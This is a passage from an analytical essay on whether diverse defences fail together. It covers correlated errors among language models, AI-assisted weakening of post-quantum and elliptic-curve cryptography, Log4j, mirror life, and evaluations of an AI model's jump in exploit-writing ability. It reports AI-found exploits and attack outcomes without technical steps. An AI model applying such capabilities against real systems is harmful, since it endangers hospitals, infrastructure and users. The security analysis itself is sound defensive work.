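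Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one version to 131 for a group of three, and about 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. But this threefold improvement is much smaller than the 19-fold improvement for the students' programs. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, and for ordinary reliability they may be right. For defence against a capability jump, the 121 identical pairs outweigh the better average, because an attacker who discovered that one mistake would have a way into programs that looked unrelated.

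### AI models that make the same mistakes

Defenders increasingly rely on AI models to write software, look for flaws in it and fix them. If twenty hospitals use AI products from several companies, their defences will appear diverse, but how diverse they are depends on how often the models behind those products make the same mistakes.

Outside computer security, language models often make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models made forecasts on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared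 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters.

Results on code are less extreme. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. A vote among five programs raised the share that were fully correct from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking a model to be unconventional made hardly any difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the program must handle, than on ordinary inputs. Attackers look for unusual inputs, so tests on ordinary ones may overstate the diversity attackers would face.

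Studies of security work also mostly find overlap. *QuiLL* (2025) reports that different models largely detected the same flaws, and that no model could explain several others. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found test samples on which every model failed, including a model built for security. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), several models generally repaired the same real flaws, so combining them added little. However, *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each model caught some vulnerable code that others missed. These findings are compatible, since a second model can catch some extra flaws while others remain that neither can detect.

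That core matters most in a capability jump. Suppose defenders have used this year's models to clean up their software. The remaining flaws will be the ones those models tend to miss, and they will be much the same in every organisation. A new model that can detect them would then find everyone's remaining weaknesses at once. The cleanup would have made the systems safer against ordinary attackers but also more alike in how they fail.

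The evidence conflicts on whether better models will share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or basic design. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct patterns of failure. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. The first measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues tested whether two programs failed the same tests more often than their failure rates would predict. Companies have also replaced many of the models tested, so the exact rates will have changed. It is therefore unsafe to infer diversity from a list of suppliers.

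He and Yu (2026) conclude in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that when several AI checkers must approve an action, adding one from a different company improves safety only if it measurably reduces the chance that many checkers approve the same bad action. Ghanem (2026) proposes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence would predict. A ratio of 1 means independence, and lower values mean that the two defenders complement each other. The ratio is 50 in the example with 2% hard inputs and about 36 for two randomly chosen programs from the 1986 experiment.

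### When alternatives make a network less secure

Diversity seems to help less than is often claimed, and it can also do harm, as Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues found when they simulated attacks on a computer network (*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, 2021). Their model represents each application, library function (ready-made code that programs call) and operating system function as a separate point, and links points when one can call or communicate with the other. Each point may contain flaws. The attacker's capability is the fraction of all flaws in the network that the attacker has methods to exploit. They compared networks that run the same software everywhere with networks that mix several versions.

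Whether diversity improved security depended heavily on how well made the alternatives were. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of being able to break the best available program and a 30% chance for each of three inferior rivals, independently of one another. If every computer runs the best program, there is a 10% chance that attackers break into all of them and a 90% chance that they break into none. If each of the four programs runs on a quarter of the computers, the chance that all the computers are broken into drops to about 0.3%. But the average share of computers broken into rises from 10% to 25%, and the chance that attackers get in somewhere rises from 10% to 69%.

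The better arrangement depends on the consequences of failure. For separate hospitals that can take in one another's patients, the mixed arrangement may be worth its extra failures, because it nearly eliminates the chance that all of them are down at once. For a single company whose computers trust one another, it is probably worse, because an attacker who gets into one computer may be able to reach the rest.

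Chen and colleagues also found that, at a fixed level of attacker capability, more diversity can improve security as long as there are always some flaws the attacker cannot exploit. This condition can quickly stop holding as attackers become more capable. Suppose ten products each contain 20 flaws, none shared, and attackers can exploit each flaw independently with the same probability. If that probability is 1%, each product has about an 18% chance of being compromised, and the chance that all ten are compromised is around one in 25 million. At 10%, those chances rise to 88% and 27%. At 50%, all ten are almost certain to be compromised. The products are equally diverse in each case, but they fail together because each has so many flaws that a capable attacker will find a usable one in every product.

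Reducing the number of flaws in each product restores much of the benefit of diversity. With two flaws in each product instead of 20, attackers who could exploit 10% of flaws would break a given product with a probability of 19%, and all ten would fall about once in 16 million cases. Chen and colleagues found that one of the two most effective strategies was to reduce the number of flaws or keep attackers from obtaining the means to exploit them. The other was to block any function call or communication that the operators had not explicitly authorised. When diversity helped, it helped more at several layers (applications, libraries and operating systems) than at one. Chen and colleagues also warn that a model that assumes independent flaws will overestimate how hard the attacker has to work. These results come from simulations, so they show which conditions matter but not how often real networks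 meet them.

### Abilities that improve separately

All the calculations above treat capability as a single quantity, but an attacker can become far better at one thing without improving at another. A new method for finding software flaws doesn't help anyone forge a doctor's signature or pick a lock.

Suppose attackers can have two abilities, breaking software and deceiving people, and ordinary attackers score 0 on both. Hospitals' strength against each ability has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the narrow group of the earlier threshold example, and strength against one is unrelated to strength against the other. Attackers can reach some hospitals only through software, because staff have no power to let an intruder in, and others only through staff, because the important systems are not connected to any network. A third kind is open to either route, and a fourth requires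 the attacker to succeed at both, for example by taking over a computer and persuading a person to confirm the order by telephone. The table gives the share of each kind that fails.

| Attackers' scores (software, deception) | Open through software only | Open through staff only | Open through either | Attacker must succeed at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.27% | 0.0002% |
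| 6, 0 | 99.9% | 0.13% | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| 6, 3 | 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 6, 6 | 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

A jump in software skill alone defeats nearly every hospital that can be breached through software, but hospitals that can be breached only through their staff stay as safe as before. If a country has equal numbers of each kind, about half its hospitals survive a jump that would have defeated 99.9% of them had they all been open through software. If attackers must get through both software and staff to breach a hospital, nearly every hospital survives.

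The column for hospitals open through either route is the reason for caution, because most real organisations belong there. They have networked computers and staff who answer the telephone, and as Geer and colleagues put it, "the attacker only has to find one unblocked means of attack". A hospital that trains its staff very well will still fall to a jump in software skill if its computers are as exposed as everyone else's. So two hospitals with different strengths may both fail to the same jump, and they are protected by being closed to the route that has suddenly become easy. Closing a route usually means giving something up, such as remote access or quick approvals.

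The other uncertainty is whether abilities improve separately. Among hospitals vulnerable only through their staff, raising the deception score in the table from 0 to 3 increases the share that fail from about one in 700 to one in two. A new mathematical technique for breaking codes would probably improve only one ability. A general AI model might improve several, since the same training could make it better at writing code, understanding an unfamiliar system and composing a convincing message. The case for treating abilities as separate dimensions is therefore stronger for narrow advances than for general ones.

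Some differences between defences seem to matter more than the choice of supplier. Ghanem argues that two AI models trained on similar data will tend to miss the same flaws, whereas fixed-rule tools and mathematical proofs about a program don't share those blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover. On this view, a hospital that combines an AI reviewer with a proof that one class of error is absent has more diversity than one with three AI reviewers. Ghanem bases this argument on how the methods work, and presents the article's central claims as hypotheses to test. The argument fits Littlewood and Miller's result, since methods that work differently are more likely to fail on different inputs.

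### How much damage diversity can contain

The most useful way to limit damage is to cap the share of defenders that any one ability would defeat. If no weakness is common to more than a share g of the defenders, and attackers gain k separate abilities before anyone can respond, they can defeat at most k × g of them. Under the limit of half that Geer and colleagues proposed, one new ability could disable half the hospitals in a country, and the rest would each have to treat twice as many patients. Two new abilities could disable them all. If no weakness were common to more than a tenth, two abilities could disable a fifth of the hospitals, and the rest would each have to treat a quarter more patients. Hospitals might manage a quarter more patients for a while, but they could hardly manage twice as many.

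The number k depends on the kind of jump. Someone who finds one unusual flaw has gained one ability, however powerful. A system that makes flaws easy to find may find one in every product on the market, and then a small g gives little protection unless the products have few flaws. Diversity therefore protects best against a narrow advance, when the alternative products are well made and the surviving parts of a service have spare capacity.

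The value of g has to be estimated from evidence about how defenders fail. A regulator who counted brands would have rated the AI-written interceptor programs as highly diverse, since they were written with five coding tools in three languages, yet more than a quarter of them contained the same geometry mistake. Testing the programs together on difficult inputs would have revealed it. But such tests can find only weaknesses that testers currently know how to trigger. They may miss a shared encryption method or software library that nobody has yet seen fail, and if it did fail, ten apparently separate groups would fail together.

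## What do diverse defenders still have in common?

Twenty hospitals could use twenty brands of firewall, but nearly all of them would still encrypt their connections with one of the same few methods, because most of the internet does. A shared foundation is a component or assumption that otherwise different defenders all rely on. When one fails, a single new ability can threaten nearly every defender, so the share of defenders open to it (g in the last section's calculation) is close to 100%.

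### The assumption under public-key encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, both sides use the same secret key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. Public-key encryption removes that difficulty. A website publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. A visitor's browser uses the published key to check that the site is genuine and to agree on a fresh secret key, even if someone is listening. The browser and the site then use that secret key to encrypt the rest of the conversation symmetrically.

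If attackers could work out private keys, they could read patient records sent between a hospital and a laboratory, including any traffic they had recorded years earlier. They could also forge digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update comes from its supplier. Even a hospital with excellent staff and well-kept machines would then install the attackers' program as a routine update.

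A private key stays secret only because calculating it from the public key would take too long. The RSA method, introduced in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. The other common method relies on a similar one-way step with points on an elliptic curve. Nobody has proved that these steps are hard for ordinary computers to reverse, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, a major open question in mathematics. Confidence in these methods therefore rests mostly on the many able people who have tried and failed to break them.

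RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on different mathematical problems but share a weakness. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could break both, though nobody has yet built one large enough to do it. Cryptographers have since developed post-quantum methods, which rely on problems they think would be hard even for a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public competitions to choose which to standardize. Its two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

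Hospitals can choose among dozens of firewalls, but public-key encryption relies on only a few kinds of hard problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) explains that symmetric methods only have to scramble data thoroughly, which designers can do in many ways. Public-key methods need a problem with a lot of mathematical structure, and mathematicians know only a handful that work. The same structure may also give an attacker a way in.

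### From SIKE to the AI findings of 2026

Cryptographers measure strength in bits. A method has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps, far more than any computer could perform, and each bit lost halves the work. They call a method broken when an attack takes fewer steps than its designers promised, even if it is still too many to carry out. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) therefore distinguishes a weakness in a method's mathematical design, which lowers its strength, from a practical attack on the complete method. Either one affects every correct copy of the method, so a software patch can't fix it as it could a programming error.

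SIKE, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the complete method in 2022 with about an hour's computation on an ordinary PC. No system in use depended on it. If hospitals had adopted it, they would have seen no series of small failures beforehand, because the method went from apparently safe to useless in one step.

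The AI findings of 2026 were less complete. In July, the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had weakened HAWK, a lattice-based method for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and Anthropic reported that the model improved on the best known attack in 60 hours. For HAWK-512, the number of steps needed to find a key fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108, a factor of at least four trillion. A less cautious estimate is near 2^81, which is roughly what Anthropic meant when it said the key strength was cut in half.

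The researchers also recovered working keys for HAWK-256, a small version set as a challenge, in a few hours on one server. HAWK-512 remained out of practical reach, and HAWK was only a candidate, so no deployed system was at risk. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the findings in June, and they withdrew it about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum.

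The same model improved an attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. The best attack on seven rounds dated from 2013. The model lowered its overall complexity, a measure of the resources it needs, from 2^99 to about 2^96. That is roughly a sixfold reduction, but the attack is still impossible to carry out. The full ten rounds are unaffected, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that neither result affects any system in use.

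McEliece, the oldest post-quantum method, relies on error-correcting codes, unlike the lattice schemes. It had resisted attack for nearly 50 years. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack that, by preliminary estimates, brings the computation needed to find a key below the thresholds NIST had set. This reduces McEliece's safety margin but doesn't make the attack practical, since those thresholds are far above what anyone can compute. NIST had not made McEliece a standard, and few systems use it.

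In none of these cases could an attacker have read anyone's messages. That is some reassurance, but researchers had mostly tested candidates and weakened versions, which exist for people to attack in public. The pace of these results matters more to a defender judging the chance of a jump. In the same month, another group using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found a weaker attack on HAWK by a different mathematical method, and a third effort recovered previously unsolved McEliece challenge keys, so the ability was not limited to one company. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, a publishable result now takes about $100,000 and a week of computing.

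The greater concern in the article is methods that few experts have examined, such as the private ciphers inside industrial equipment. One of the model's other results supports this. LEA is an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, with 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed about 2^86 steps, while the model's attack finished in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher, which has 11 more rounds, remains unbroken.

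### The warnings of December 2026

The public alarm at the end of 2026 mixed two sets of findings, one published and one secret. Anthropic published the first set on 30 November, in four papers about lattices. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three contain results that support the security of lattice methods. The fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

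The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers that saw the work in advance, called the attack "galactic", a term for methods that are faster in theory but need too much computation ever to run. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. The panel found nothing that would help an ordinary computer, and no quantum improvement against lattices with less internal structure. The papers therefore put no current system at risk. But Anthropic said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", and the panel expects other researchers to improve the attack. It is not known whether they could ever make it practical.

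The secret findings came to light two days later, on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's classified systems, told the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. It said AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which is two sentences long and does not mention the discoveries.

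On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the two companies responsible. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that each company's researchers had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies, while testing models not yet released. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods and have moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

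In the threshold model, such a discovery becomes a capability jump once attackers make it too. The number of defenders that then fail depends on how hard the weaknesses are to exploit.

No government or AI company has said publicly which methods are affected, how much weaker they are or what an attack would cost. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement of 3 December names no algorithms, and that the confidence it expresses seems to concern only the published lattice work. Other claims rest on inference and hearsay, some of it from well-placed people.

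In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptographic code for a popular programming language, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. That singles out P-256 and Curve25519, which secure most connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum methods. The NSA did not list RSA, and it suggested RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. Because the agencies reported no progress in building quantum computers, Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary ones.

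The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objects that P-256's absence now is weak evidence of a new break, because the NSA dropped it from its own approved list a decade ago. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe any listed method as broken or weakened.

Other reports are consistent with what Valsorda says but are harder to assess. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer, added to a blog post that a "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Cook (2026), in *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, repeats a rumour that a curve of n bits gives only n/3 bits of security, rather than the n/2 that experts had believed.

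If that were true, P-256 would offer about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and an attack would take roughly seven trillion times less computation than expected. It might be affordable for a rich state but not for an ordinary criminal, which would fit the official phrase "immediate and widespread". P-384 would offer 128 bits, which would fit the NSA's willingness to keep it as a stopgap. But the NSA's old preference for P-384 would have produced the same advice, so that fit proves little. The people repeating these accounts may also have heard them from the same few sources, which would make the five reports only slightly stronger evidence than one.

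Some experts think the alarm is overblown. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories, which set a strategic priority and did not announce an emergency. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. An unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) that "bank accounts are not being drained" (*The world is not ending*).

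The companies' statement two days after Geller's article weakened the claim that there was no evidence, because it confirmed that the mathematical weaknesses are real. It supported the narrower claim, which both the sceptics and the officials accept, that nobody is known to be able to read ordinary traffic. The companies' actions are a better guide to how seriously they take the weaknesses than anyone's statements, because moving a large company's systems years ahead of schedule is expensive. Google also plans that on 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities (int08h, 2026, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*).

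### One foundation replaces another

If everyone follows the advice, defenders will replace one shared foundation with another. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on structured lattices, so a practical attack on structured lattices would expose both key agreement and signatures. They are also newer than the methods they replace, which is why Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency. The review panel advised organisations to combine methods with different mathematical foundations, so that one break can't defeat all their protection. Many already do. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method.

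The change itself affects every defender at about the same time. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems, and cites the November fault that grounded flights across the United States as an example of the damage network changes can do. A hospital whose records system fails during the migration is no better off than one whose system an attacker has shut down. The risk of rushing is probably worth taking for systems that handle long-lived secrets, because attackers can record traffic now and read it later. The case for haste is much weaker for a hospital's appointment reminders.

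The cryptographer Matthew Green took a more hopeful view in July, after the HAWK result (quoted in Willison 2026). He argued that this is about the best time for AI to become good at attacking public-key methods, because the world is already replacing them. He expects weak candidates to fall before anyone depends on them and the survivors to deserve more trust, unless AI undermines all the hard problems these methods rely on together.

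According to AI Frontiers, symmetric encryption and some forms of digital signature would probably survive in that case, but strangers could no longer agree on a secret key in public. They would need an intermediary that both already trusted, and the intermediary could read their messages, or a government could order it to. Relying on intermediaries would push a decentralised system towards central control, regardless of what anyone preferred. The article suggests dividing the role among several providers in different countries, so that, for example, three out of five would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key.

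### Log4j, the library nobody had listed

Unlike encryption, which experts knew about and watched, Log4j was a foundation that most of its users didn't know they had. It is a free library, maintained by volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, that Java programs use to record events. In late November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a flaw that had been in the library since 2013, and the flaw became public on 9 December. Anyone who could get a vulnerable program to record a message of their choosing might be able to take control of the computer. Many programs record text that strangers send them, so the attacker often needed no password.

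Cloud services, games and industrial software from unrelated companies all contained Log4j. Google engineers who searched the main public collection of Java packages found more than 17,000 affected. Over 80% of these used Log4j only indirectly, through at least one other package. An organisation could have chosen varied suppliers and still had the same flaw in every product, without Log4j appearing on any invoice.

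The flaw did less damage than many experts had feared. In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company specialists, reported that attackers had exploited it less than many had predicted, and that the board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw. This was probably partly because the repair was a small change to one library, and thousands of technicians spent December 2021 applying it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the work. Attackers also had to exploit the flaw differently in different products, which fits the argument that each design requires new work from them. But the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, and a shared component is hard to repair completely when nobody has a list of where it is used.

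The Log4j flaw is evidence for both sides of the main dispute. It reached an enormous number of unrelated defenders at once, as the pessimists would expect. But most of them avoided serious harm, because they learned of the flaw at nearly the same time as attackers and could repair it themselves. A mathematical weakness in encryption can't be patched this way. The encryption method has to be replaced, which takes far longer.

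### Mirror bacteria and the handedness of life

Living things may share a foundation too. Many of the molecules in a cell can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. None exists, and nobody can make one yet.

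Thirty-eight scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science* in December 2024. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror cells. They argued that immune systems recognise and destroy microbes largely through molecules whose shapes fit together, and that the mirror-image molecules of a mirror bacterium would often not fit. The bacterium might therefore evade many of the defences of humans, other animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check. They thought that making one was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

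Immune systems differ between species and between individuals, which is one reason an ordinary epidemic rarely kills a whole population. But they all inherited the same molecular handedness from a common ancestor, and none has evolved against an opponent of the opposite handedness. Hundreds of millions of years of accumulated variety would give little protection if the weakness were in a feature that never varied.

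The evidence is indirect because no mirror bacterium exists to test. It comes mostly from mirror-image proteins, which the body's enzymes break down poorly and which tend to provoke weak immune responses. A mirror bacterium might also struggle to find food, since much of what ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for it. The scientists concluded that there are still enough usable nutrients for some strains to grow. How well one would grow inside an animal remains uncertain, and that greatly affects how bad an outbreak could be.

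Later disagreement has mostly been about which research to restrict. Chemists use individual mirror-image molecules in research on medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some fear that restrictions on mirror cells would spread to this harmless work. The scientists who warned about mirror cells in 2024 had said that they did not want to restrict it. Ting Zhu, a Chinese researcher who builds mirror-image versions of biological machinery, argued in *Nature* in 2025 for keeping the distinction between mirror molecules and mirror cells clear. In the same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee made a nonbinding recommendation for a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

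The two remedies that worked for Log4j would not be available, because no one could repair the immune systems of wild animals or disconnect them until they were repaired. The most plausible protection is to stop anyone from making the organism, which may be feasible because few laboratories could attempt it. Of the cases in this section, this one most supports keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation altogether.

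### How to notice a shared foundation before it fails

Finding out what defenders have in common is easier than predicting which part of it will fail. The NSA's guidance, as Valsorda quotes it, tells operators to record which algorithms each system uses for key agreement, signatures and the certificates that prove identity. The software equivalent is a list of every library in a product, including those that other libraries bring in. A hospital with such a list could have searched it for Log4j in minutes.

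Counting the names on such a list can mislead, as counting brands does. RSA and elliptic curves are separate entries on an inventory, but a large enough quantum computer could break both. An inspector has to ask what would need to be true for each protection to work, and keep asking until the answers stop changing. Regulators could then count how many hospitals would still be protected if a given assumption turned out to be false. They can do this without knowing how likely the failure is, which makes the count more useful than an estimate of the probability.

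Some cryptographic foundations show signs of weakness before they fail. AES can be studied with fewer rounds, and the best attack on seven rounds has improved by only a factor of about six since 2013, so a threat to ten rounds would probably show up first as faster progress on eight or nine. Small versions of HAWK served the same purpose. There was no such warning before SIKE was broken. Where defenders can choose between methods of equal estimated strength, one whose security margin can be measured is preferable.

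Specialists may also know where the weak point is before anyone can exploit it. In 2025 the mathematicians van Gent and Pulles proved that a certain kind of symmetry, if one existed for HAWK, would halve the size of the problem an attacker has to solve, but they knew of no such symmetry. NIST had asked researchers in its review to look harder at the same part of the design, and the AI model then found the symmetry there. A regulator could collect such doubts about the foundations hospitals depend on and pay for people or AI systems to investigate them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' ability to break codes before releasing them, partly for this reason.

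A foundation's age is less informative than the effort people have spent attacking it. AI Frontiers estimates from the number of papers in the field's main archive, about 2,300 in 2025, that only a few thousand researchers work on cryptography, with perhaps a few hundred on any one family of post-quantum methods. McEliece's 50 years of resistance are evidence that it can withstand a small community of attackers. AI systems that follow up every unpromising lead can add more scrutiny in a year than some methods have received since their invention. A method that survives this scrutiny will have better evidence of its security than any method has had so far.

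Public records also leave out breaks that their finders kept secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies reported, and there is no public evidence either way. Intelligence agencies and criminal groups both have reason to hide a code-breaking method. So a foundation with no reported flaw may already have failed for some of its users, and they could not tell from their own records.

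Defenders can prepare without knowing which shared foundation will fail. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the real measure of readiness as the ability to change algorithms, rather than confidence in any one of them. Most organisations do badly on that measure. NIST estimates that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use, and some equipment can't accept new ones at all. By taking an inventory, a hospital can find any medical scanners of that kind, where an encryption failure would last longest.

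## Did the 2026 jump in AI hacking ability defeat many defenders at once?

The closest thing yet to a real test of the two positions began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was much better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks, and it found flaws in products from largely unconnected makers. No general collapse had followed by early December. This does little to support the case for diversity, because Anthropic had given the model to selected defenders, and the attackers who might have caused a collapse did not have it.

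### How large the jump was

To break into software, an attacker usually has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do something the owner would not allow. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In two weeks it found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, 14 of which Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated as high severity. The researchers then had it try several hundred times to exploit the flaws, at a cost of about $4,000, and it succeeded twice. Both exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, which stops code on a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The researchers thought the gap between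 finding and exploiting flaws gave defenders the advantage, but was unlikely to last very long.

About a month later, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the new model, which produced a working exploit 181 times and got partway on 29 more attempts. The 181 are successful attempts, not separate ways into Firefox. The exploits worked only on the part of the browser that runs web programs, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in its next release. A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Mythos Preview took full control of a program in ten of them, while Opus 4.6 never did.

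Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. They report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning. These tests measured only attacks on software, so they don't show whether the model also became better at deceiving people.

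Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

A lead in months shows how Claude Mythos Preview compares with other AI models, but the threshold model needs the size of the jump relative to the spread of defences, which these benchmarks don't measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came closer by running Mythos Preview against simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up over earlier models, especially on attacks with many stages. But the institute could not tell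 whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT. This is the most important gap in the measurements because the strongest defenders largely determine whether everyone fails together.

The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Across 21 large organisations, serious flaws on public record were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and more searching finds more flaws with any model. Epoch AI cites the code library curl, where Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms after the maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. The security company AISLE showed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although Fortune (2026) noted that AISLE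 had given the models the passages of code containing them.

In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had not revealed how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on the company's work with defenders, partly answered them. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. Epoch AI's researchers think the model is better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

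If earlier models could already find most of the flaws, defenders were more exposed before April than they realised. Then it suddenly became easier to turn a flaw into an attack.

### Flaws in every major product

Advocates of diversity have a harder time answering the breadth of the findings. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. Another had gone undetected for 16 years, despite extensive automated testing, in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on.

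A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. At that price, searching ten unrelated products would cost about $200,000, which a successful criminal gang could afford. Attackers still have to pay again for each new design, but finding flaws now costs little.

But the flaws were not equally useful, and finding one in a product did not always make it possible to control that product. The one in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over. The researchers thought the one in FFmpeg would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' computing separate, but it could not produce a working exploit.

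By October the second ability had spread further. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) explains what each attack could do and when the makers fixed the flaws.

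| Product | What the attack achieves | What it needs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs the attacker's program on the computer, outside the sandbox | The user opens a web page (shown on a Mac) | 20 October |
| Safari | Lets a website read data from other sites where the user is signed in | The user visits a malicious page | 29 June |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone in hand | Done, according to Anthropic |
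| Windows | Crashes a server and keeps it down | The server accepts a newer web protocol, HTTP/3 | April |
| Linux | Takes full control of a server without a login | The server uses a particular network feature | 15 October |

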